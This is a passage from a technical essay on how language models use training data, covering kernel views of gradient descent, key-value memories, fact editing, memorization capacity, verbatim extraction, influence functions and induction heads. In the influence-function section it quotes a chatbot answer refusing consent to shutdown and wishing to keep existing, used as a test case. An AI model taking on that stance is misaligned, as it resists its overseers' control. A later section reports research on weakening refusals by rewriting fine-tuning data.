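The coefficients aᵢ and b depend on the new input, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients. The derivation also assumes that the weights follow a smooth path, but real training takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that steps of practical size depart noticeably from that path, and they derived a version that needs no approximation. For each step, it evaluates the gradient for the new input along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, but keeps the gradients for the training examples at their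 values from the start of the step. Adding the resulting changes in output to the network's initial output gives its final output exactly.

This exact version is generally a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. Bell and colleagues show that these merge into a single kernel machine if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training. The usual classification loss, which is also the loss for next-token prediction, meets this condition. If the network's output is the log-probability of the right answer, the loss is minus that output, so its derivative is always −1. The network must also give the same output for every input before training, so Bell and colleagues initially set the last layer's weights to zero. They calculated the kernel for small image classifiers and used it to reproduce the networks' outputs to machine precision.

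The mathematics is correct, but it supports much less than Domingos concluded from it. The network learns the similarity measure that these formulas use. In the dual form of a layer deep inside a transformer, xₜ is the hidden state that the layers below computed from a passage, using their weights at that point in training. The gradients in the path kernel also change as the weights change. Whether "Thanks for all the" and "Cheers for all the" count as similar therefore depends on what the network has learned about language, and the formulas don't explain how it learned this.

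The formula is also not evidence that a given model memorizes its training examples, because it applies equally to networks that don't. Suppose gradient descent trains two networks on modular addition. One learns an algorithm and correctly answers problems that were missing from its training examples, while the other memorizes the training problems and gets all others wrong. Each network's answer to 8 + 6 is a similarity-weighted sum over its training examples.

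Finally, language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Most are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Adam therefore scales the entries of eₜxₜᵀ differently, so an example's contribution is no longer its error signal times a single dot product. Domingos left open whether the theorem extends to such methods. Bell and colleagues state that their formula can accommodate adaptive step sizes, but with Adam the similarity between two examples would also depend on the gradients of all the other examples in recent batches.

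Even when the sum is exact, an example's term does not equal the difference that removing the example would make, because training without it would have followed a different path. Influence functions are meant to estimate that difference. To find out what the finished weights do, researchers have to examine the weights directly.

### Keys and values in the feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer block. With small constant terms left out, such a layer computes

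FF(x) = ReLU(xKᵀ)V

where K and V are its two matrices and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K works as a key. If its dot product with the hidden state x is positive, the layer adds the corresponding row of V, the value, multiplied by that dot product. These keys and values are rows of the finished weights, so this description doesn't need a record of training.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied what activates the keys in a 16-layer model trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. The model has 65,536 keys, or one for about every 1,600 training tokens, so it couldn't have a separate key for each context. They picked 160 keys at random and searched the training text for the 25 sentence openings that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared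 by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average.

Most of the patterns in the lower layers concerned wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common from the tenth layer up. One key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

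To see what the values contribute, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix, which shows the token it promotes most. If each pair stored a passage and its continuation, this token should usually be the one that followed the passage that best activated the key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was, and in the upper layers the agreement reached only 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so some values do carry information about what comes next. (The test may be unfair to the lower layers, because their vectors may not be in a form that the unembedding matrix can translate.)

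The layers also combine many memories. A typical context activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer's total output promoted most was not the top token of any single value. The layers match their input against patterns learned from many passages of the training text, and usually combine hundreds of these patterns to make a prediction.

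It is less clear how many keys stand for something a person could name. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared the keys and values of several newer models with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The two did about equally well on a benchmark with eight measures. One measure has a language model describe in words what activates a feature, then use that description to predict where else the feature will be active. On this measure, the keys in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024, scored 0.71 and the autoencoder scored 0.78. But a network with random, untrained weights scored 0.68, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

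One of the researchers also inspected 50 features from each method without knowing which method they came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 keys or 35 of the 50 autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns for every key, but they needed only three similar examples out of 25 to count a pattern. The key-value description fits the algebra of every feed-forward layer, but most of the keys inspected in this newer model had no recognizable meaning.

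### How a model recalls a single fact

Facts are easier to study than text in general because each has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in a city) and an answer (Seattle). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, that produce the answer. They ran the model three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third they kept the same noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

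Meng and colleagues recovered 8.7 points by restoring the state at the last token of the subject, "Needle", in layer 15. Restoring only the feed-forward contributions around that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

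They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. It changes the second matrix in one feed-forward layer by adding the product of two vectors, the same kind of change as a single training step in the dual form. They chose the vectors so that the key for "Space Needle" would produce a value that made the model answer "Paris", with as little effect as possible on other keys. On a standard test, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Models given ordinary further training on the new fact did almost as well, at 99.6%, but gave the new answer only 47.2% of the time when the question was reworded. ROME's edits worked much better on reworded questions and mostly left other facts unchanged. This is hard to explain if the model holds a fact only as part of a particular sentence.

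The edits show that the layer can store a fact, but not that it stored the original fact. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any given fact equally well.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple". They prevented the last position from drawing on the subject's tokens, such as "Beats Music", for a few layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers.

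From these and other interventions, Geva and colleagues reconstructed a three-step process. First, the early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. Multiplying that hidden state by the unembedding matrix shows which words it is associated with. For "Iron Man", these words included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Second, the relation passes to the last position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions. They studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, so the process may not describe what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

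Part of this process is retrieval, since a representation of the subject brings up information that training put into the weights. But the early layers bring up many attributes of the subject at once, most of them irrelevant to the question, and no single training sentence has to contain them all. The two studies disagree about where the information is. Meng and colleagues point to the middle feed-forward layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasize earlier ones and found that the attention heads' own weights often link subjects to attributes. The process runs from subject to answer, which may partly explain the reversal curse, a failure to recall facts in the opposite direction. It doesn't cover questions that need several facts in sequence.

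### How much the weights can hold

Researchers can roughly limit how much text a model could store, whatever form it takes, by measuring how much random data it memorizes. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. A model that gives a sequence the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If a trained model can encode one of these sequences in 100 bits, it has memorized the other 604.

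As Morris and colleagues increased the number of training sequences, the total amount a model memorized rose and then leveled off. The limit was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision went unused.

Other experiments give different figures. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. It reports 2.0 bits per weight for an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights, though the true capacity may be higher. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per weight when small transformers had to memorize random labels. The figure evidently depends a good deal on the task and the training, and 3.6 bits per weight is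 toward the high end.

Longer training can also raise the amount of information stored per weight. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier experiments in which models stored about 1 bit per weight after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000 times. In their own experiments, one-layer transformers saw up to 49,920 random facts as many as 40,000 times each. The number of facts a model could fully memorize grew exponentially with the length of its hidden states, much faster than in earlier studies. But this result covers only the weights outside the embedding table, which had a row for every entity and so grew with the number of facts. Total storage can't grow exponentially with the total number of weights, because a weight stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information.

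Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. At about four bytes of raw text per token, the training text comes to 60 TB, nearly 17,000 times as much. Morris and colleagues put the training text at about 7 TB on disk, which is still over 1,900 times what the model could hold. Even if every weight used all of its 16 bits, the total would be just 16 GB.

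English text is predictable, so comparing the model's capacity with the size of the raw text exaggerates the gap. Llama-2 70B reached a perplexity of 4.65 on human-written documents, which corresponds to 2.2 bits per token. Compressed to that level, the whole training text would take up about 4 TB, still more than 1,000 times the model's capacity. That capacity, 28.8 billion bits, would be enough for about 13 billion such tokens, less than a thousandth of the training text, and only if the model stored nothing else. So the weights cannot hold most of the training text in a recoverable form, which rules out a literal version of the matching account, but they could hold a great many individual passages.

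Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, after removing duplicates. The models memorized small collections. Once a collection contained more information than a model could hold, the model memorized individual samples less and began to predict unseen text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for each sample has to save space by using what samples have in common. Models trained on the largest collections reproduced the rest of a training passage no more often than the rest of a passage they had never seen.

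### Passages that models reproduce

Training text from the internet contains many duplicates, and models reproduce some of it. The usual test for this is to give the model the beginning of a training passage, always pick the most likely next token, and check whether the continuation matches the original exactly. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) show that this test misses most of the passages a model can reproduce. It misses passages that random sampling would sometimes produce but that aren't the most likely continuation, and it rejects copies that differ by as little as a comma.

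Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability of generating the next 50, allowing up to five tokens to be inserted, deleted or replaced. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least one in 1,000. To reproduce all 50 tokens exactly with that probability, a model has to give the right token a probability of about 0.87 at a typical step. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, on a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text. By the usual test, the model could reproduce 0.61% of them. By the new method, the figure was 2.57%, which is a lower bound because the search can miss some variants. The rate stayed near zero for passages written after the model's training, so in this case the model was not simply guessing predictable text.

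The share can be much higher for a famous book. In tests of Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 240 extractable passages for the model with 7 billion weights and 4,324 for the one with 70 billion. Their figures imply that about 39% of the passages they tested were extractable from the larger model. Of those 4,324 passages, 1,606 were extractable only because of the variants, since the exact text fell below the threshold. In 1,289 cases the exact text could not appear under their sampling settings, which allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the book, or may be applying what it has learned about normal variation in English.

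*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes an even more extreme case, in which Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. If the model always picks the most likely token, the same prompt produces the same text on the same hardware. Most of the differences from the paper's reference copy are in formatting or are American spellings in place of British ones. The model may also have trained on an American edition, so the spellings don't show that it altered the text.

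Lemley and Cooper describe memorization as a property of the model's probabilities. After the right opening, the distribution at every step is so concentrated that one continuation, or a few close variants, takes most of the probability. In the information-theoretic sense, the model stores these passages, and the matching account is close to the truth for them. But nobody can generally point to the weights that hold a given page, as they could point to a file on a disk. In 2025 a German court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training pictures. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide such cases by how easily someone can get the work out of the model.

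## Can an output be traced to particular training documents?

When a model reproduces a page of *The Great Gatsby*, the source is obvious. Most outputs don't match any single document so closely. Tracing them means asking how the output would change if a given document had been missing from the training text or had been given more weight. Attempts to answer this question are called training-data attribution.

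The direct method is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two models' outputs. This requires a full training run for every document tested. The result would also be noisy, because two training runs on identical text can produce models that differ by more than the effect of removing one document.

### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Hampel introduced them to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N documents. Now add one more term, the loss on document z multiplied by a small number ε, and find the new minimum. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a copy of z, and −1/N to removing one. The gradient of the total is zero at the new minimum, and differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives the rate at which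 the weights move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability the model gives to an answer. The influence of z on f is then

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Training on z pushes the weights in the direction −∇L(z, θ), and ∇f(θ) gives the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse shrinks the push in directions where moving the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training text, and enlarges it where moving them would raise that loss only slightly. Without H, the formula would be a dot product of two gradients, like the path kernel but computed only at the end of training.

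We can check the estimate on a model with one weight, θ, which estimates an average. With the loss ½(θ − x)² and the data 1, 2 and 3, θ is 2 and H is 1. For a new example, 6, the gradient of the loss is 2 − 6 = −4, so the example's influence on θ is 4. Adding one copy means ε = 1/3, so the formula predicts a rise of 1.33. The true average of the four numbers is 3, a rise of 1. The formula overshoots because it extrapolates along a straight line, but with millions of examples this error would be negligible.

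The derivation assumes a single best set of weights and a training run that has reached it, but large language models have many equally good sets, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. H may then have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead estimate how the finished weights would shift if z counted slightly more, while a penalty kept the weights and the model's other predictions close to what they are now. They replace H in the formula with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian that is always invertible once the small positive number λ is added to its diagonal. The result describes the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of training without z.

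For a model with 52 billion weights, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, the full matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. They also held the attention weights fixed and scored only the feed-forward layers. Calculating a gradient for every training passage would have taken as much compute as training the model, so they searched a sample of at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. On a model with 810 million weights, the scores tracked the answers to the modified question better than plain gradient dot products did. Nobody has checked scores at the 52-billion scale against actual retraining, which would take far too much compute.

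### Influential texts in small and large models

Grosse and colleagues compared four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. One test used a chatbot's answer that it did not consent to being shut down and "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared little with the answer except short runs of tokens. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing" without a majority. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

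The same change appeared with a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, one of the most influential passages came from a court case over the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest model, the top two were a trigonometry solution and a worked example about average numbers of friends. Grosse and colleagues also translated two of their test cases into Korean and Turkish. English passages that influenced the English versions had almost no effect on the translations in the smallest model, but the effect grew with model size.

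These are selected examples from filtered rankings. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose score came almost entirely from a few tokens because many looked irrelevant, but they don't know whether those scores were errors or real effects. The trend is also weaker for simple facts. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top passages tended to contain that fact.

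Individual passages had small effects. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight answers whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. In the model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence. When the output was a famous quotation, the 100 most influential passages all contained nearly the same text. The method can therefore detect plain copying, but Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of it in the chatbot's ordinary answers.

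One result fits the matching account better. Grosse and colleagues made up the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, then calculated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the description of the office lowered it no further, so only the name was helping. One would expect this from the reversal curse. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the lower layers represent text the model has already read, while the upper layers form the prediction, so learning about a name in one role doesn't update it in the other. But their scores describe small changes near the finished weights, and a full training run might still teach a model both directions.

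### Answers and methods

Arithmetic questions can help distinguish retrieval from something more general, because a text that gives the answer to a calculation is usually different from one that explains how to do it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required calculation, such as evaluating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The researchers used EK-FAC to score 5 million passages of training text for their influence on each answer, then searched the 500 highest-scoring passages for the answer itself.

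| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Calculation questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

(The larger model had more obscure facts to recall, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.)

For the slope questions, the influential passages often showed how to calculate a slope. The 100 most influential passages included a formula or code for doing so for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. A passage that influenced one factual question was usually no more likely to influence another. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the calculations but needed no reasoning, and the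 correlation in influence between questions mostly disappeared.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many texts instead of retrieving answers. One objection is that the 5 million passages are a small part of the training text, and the decisive ones may have been elsewhere. They reply that sums with small numbers are too common to depend on rare documents, and that some answers were in the sample but ranked low. The evidence for the second reply is limited. Searching part of the sample, they found intermediate results outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and equations, they found just three intermediate results. The low figures in the table may therefore partly reflect a lack of answers in the sample.

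There is stronger evidence that one explanation of a method influences many different calculations. A passage with a formula for the slope does not contain the answer for two new points, so a model that uses what it learned from that passage still has to apply it to the numbers in the prompt. But the calculations were very simple, and the analysis left out attention and fine-tuning.

### Texts that state a fact

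*TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. For an early benchmark, researchers trained an existing model further on a set of short texts and kept only the questions it could answer afterwards but not before. On that benchmark, BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, found the supporting texts better than a gradient method did.

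Chang and colleagues also used BM25 for keyword search in their experiment, with TrackStar as their influence method. They think better methods might narrow the gap between the texts that state a fact and the texts that affect the answer, but also that passages which don't state the fact can really affect the answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such passages as supporting an answer through what the model expects of a subject or a relation. For instance, text about other countries' capitals could make a model more likely to answer a question about France's capital with the name of a city.

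Matlin and colleagues also distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies how training text shaped a model's behavior, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support what the model wrote. *OLMoTrace* provides corroborative evidence. It extends infini-gram to find verbatim matches and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. The search does not use the model's weights and would return the same documents if a person had typed the same sentences, so a match cannot establish that a document caused the output. It can still help a reader check a claim or spot a copied passage.

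Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well tools find the source of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it fell 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points behind a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a match into short fragments that many documents share.

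*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's answers to moral questions and found little verbatim overlap with the training text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so the 1% is weak evidence about where the decision came from.

The choice of method strongly affects which documents rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods relied on gradients, the models' hidden states, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately in their rankings, but agreement between different kinds was low and varied with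 the task. Researchers have to change the training text to find out which rankings are right, because comparing rankings only shows how much they agree.

### Removing text and training again

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without certain sentences. In one case, they used a parser to remove sentences with reflexive pronouns, such as "The boy hurt himself". They kept only the test examples that the full model got right and the second version got wrong, which gave them good reason to think the removed sentences had mattered. They then computed influence scores for the full model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences belonged to the removed group. They ranked the training sentences by how much more each one pushed the model toward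 a correct test sentence than toward an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself", to isolate the relevant feature.

With the best of three influence methods, up to 86% of the top ten training sentences came from the removed group for sentences such as "There are few cars". It was up to 51% for certain questions and for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, and 30% for reflexives. The figures for facts were lower, at 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These are still well above chance, since very few of the millions of candidate sentences supported any one fact. But for reflexives, keyword search found the right kind of sentence 100% of the time.

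Sentences outside the removed group were not necessarily mistakes, since one like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to how they scaled the scores.

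The retraining also bears on matching, because the model could apparently still pick out many facts without a sentence connecting their two parts. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training text. After the researchers removed the sentences they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, only 261 of those facts were lost, leaving about 400. Some of these may have been good guesses, since the test was multiple choice, and the filter may have missed unusual names. The models were also small, and each training run used a single random seed.

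In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust one copy of a trained model to make its output more likely and another to make it less likely. They then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. In a test on only four outputs, they retrained a small model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. Its loss on the original outputs rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods.

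In a test that took less compute, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one extra step on the top passages and measured how much the output's probability changed in either direction. With ten passages from a Wikipedia collection, the change was 77.7% for their method, 57.0% for BM25 and 8.9% for TrackStar, compared with 8.8% for random passages. Chang and colleagues had instead found TrackStar's passages more influential than BM25's. Unlike them, Berdoz and colleagues left out one of TrackStar's corrections and traced whole generated sentences, so a method's success on short factual answers may not carry over to longer text.

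### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

If influence scores are right, removing the documents that most support a behavior should weaken it, and giving them more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on the instruction data used to fine-tune four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They mainly studied whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they took the 2.5% of examples with the highest or lowest scores, deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and then retrained from the same starting point.

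Deletion and doubling had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting worked much more reliably. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave answers. The effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they studied refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives its scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher is better. The model scored 0.841 without any change to the data.

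| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite responses to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite responses to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered the model's refusal score, and doubling the weight of those that should have weakened it raised the score. Rewriting responses to discourage refusal had a large effect, especially in the examples that the ranking had linked with stronger refusal. So the ranking identified examples where changing the content mattered, but it didn't correctly predict the effect of their original content. Rewriting also had a downside. When the responses in the same examples were rewritten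 to encourage refusal, the model's score on a test of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

The predictions failed partly because the formula gives the effect of an infinitely small change in an example's weight, whereas deleting 2.5% of the examples and retraining is a large change. Matlin and colleagues warn against using an estimate for one kind of change to draw conclusions about another. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues that suggests whole documents can be too coarse a unit of analysis. Removing the 10% of documents that most influenced toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Penalizing small clusters of influential tokens during training reduced it to between a tenth and a quarter of its former level.

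Deletion can work, however, and it delayed the formation of induction heads in experiments by Chen and colleagues. Their version of the formula replaces f with a measure of how well a head performs its function, and includes only that head's weights. They also scored every sample from the period in which the heads form, instead of sampling from the whole training text. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

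Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss the formation of such heads, because the formula treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. Chen and colleagues found that the scores can still be useful here, but that the heads did not depend on the top-scoring text alone. When they randomly blocked 95% of the samples from changing the weights, the heads still developed to some extent. Evidently, many different samples push the weights the same way, and other text can make up for the blocked samples.

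A high influence score therefore identifies a document that, if the approximations hold, would make the output slightly more probable if it were given slightly more weight near the end of training. The document need not contain the answer, and the model might produce the same output without it. A low score can also mislead. For Tolstoy's line that "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way", the most influential passage that Grosse and colleagues found for their largest model quoted the sentence in full and scored only 0.009. The training data presumably contained so many copies that one more would hardly matter, but the model could not have learned the line without any of them.

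## How does the model find and reuse patterns within its prompt?

A model has access to its prompt while it answers, unlike its training text, so literal matching is easier to demonstrate in the prompt. Researchers have worked out one matching mechanism, the induction head, down to the individual matrix multiplications in small models. It is less clear how much induction heads contribute in larger models.

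### One head as a weighted average

The kernel smoothing that Shalizi identified with attention has a short formula. For known points xᵢ with outcomes yᵢ, the Nadaraya-Watson estimate of the outcome at a new point x is

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

For example, x could be the size of a house and y its price. A common similarity function K is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

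In the same notation, an attention head with query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ computes

Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ/√d)

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Transformer Dissection* that this is a kernel smoother, in which the causal mask determines which points are averaged. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* that the kernel can be Gaussian. If all queries and keys have length 1, then ‖q − kᵢ‖² = 2 − 2q · kᵢ, so the exponential above is proportional to a Gaussian kernel with h² = √d.

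Standard attention doesn't hold these lengths constant, so a longer key gets more weight than its distance from the query would justify. In the worked example with "Thanks for all the", the keys for "Thanks" and "all" are equally far from the query, but "Thanks" gets a weight of 0.53 and "all" gets 0.20 because the key for "Thanks" is longer.

The bigger difference is that a head learns its similarity measure. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) contrasts this with Nadaraya-Watson regression, which uses only the geometric distance between points. Because queries and keys come from separate matrices, the measure need not be symmetric, and *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that attention can learn any asymmetric kernel. One head may treat positions that hold the same token as similar, while another may treat only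 the position just before the current token as similar, which isn't really similarity in the everyday sense.

The likeness is also weaker for the values. A kernel smoother averages known outcomes, and in next-token prediction the outcome of an earlier context is the token that followed it. But a head's values are learned transformations of hidden states, which contain no information about later tokens because of the causal mask. A head that matches the current token with an earlier copy therefore retrieves information about that copy and what came before it, but not about what came next. A standard transformer needs a second layer to get around this limit. Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant that Santos and colleagues work with, avoids it by letting each value include information from one position ahead.

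Later layers transform a head's output further, so that output is not itself a prediction. The keys and values in those layers come from hidden states that already mix information from many positions. Kernel smoothing therefore describes a single head well but not the whole model.

### The two-layer induction head

Elhage and colleagues studied models with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Each attention head learns patterns of three tokens, in which an earlier token and the current one together raise the probability of a third. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. Most heads used these patterns for copying, by raising the probability of an earlier token where it would plausibly fit. But the patterns are crude, fixed statistics from training. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

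The two-layer models learned a more general method. Suppose each word is one token, and a prompt contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token's predecessor to its hidden state. The hidden state for "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information and its query from the current token. The query for the second "Mrs" therefore matches the key at "Dursley", because "Mrs" came before it.
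3. The value at that position carries the identity of its own token, and the head's output raises the score of "Dursley".

If the current token has not occurred before, the head puts most of its attention on a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Training statistics can't predict the next token in such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also had the structure the explanation requires, with one matrix that matches identical tokens and another that copies them. An induction head therefore applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

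Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for these heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's score. They measured how much a model benefits from a longer context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means perplexity was about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models didn't develop induction heads and showed little of this improvement.

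After the change, the models were much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A rule that repeats whatever followed the same word last time would make this mistake.

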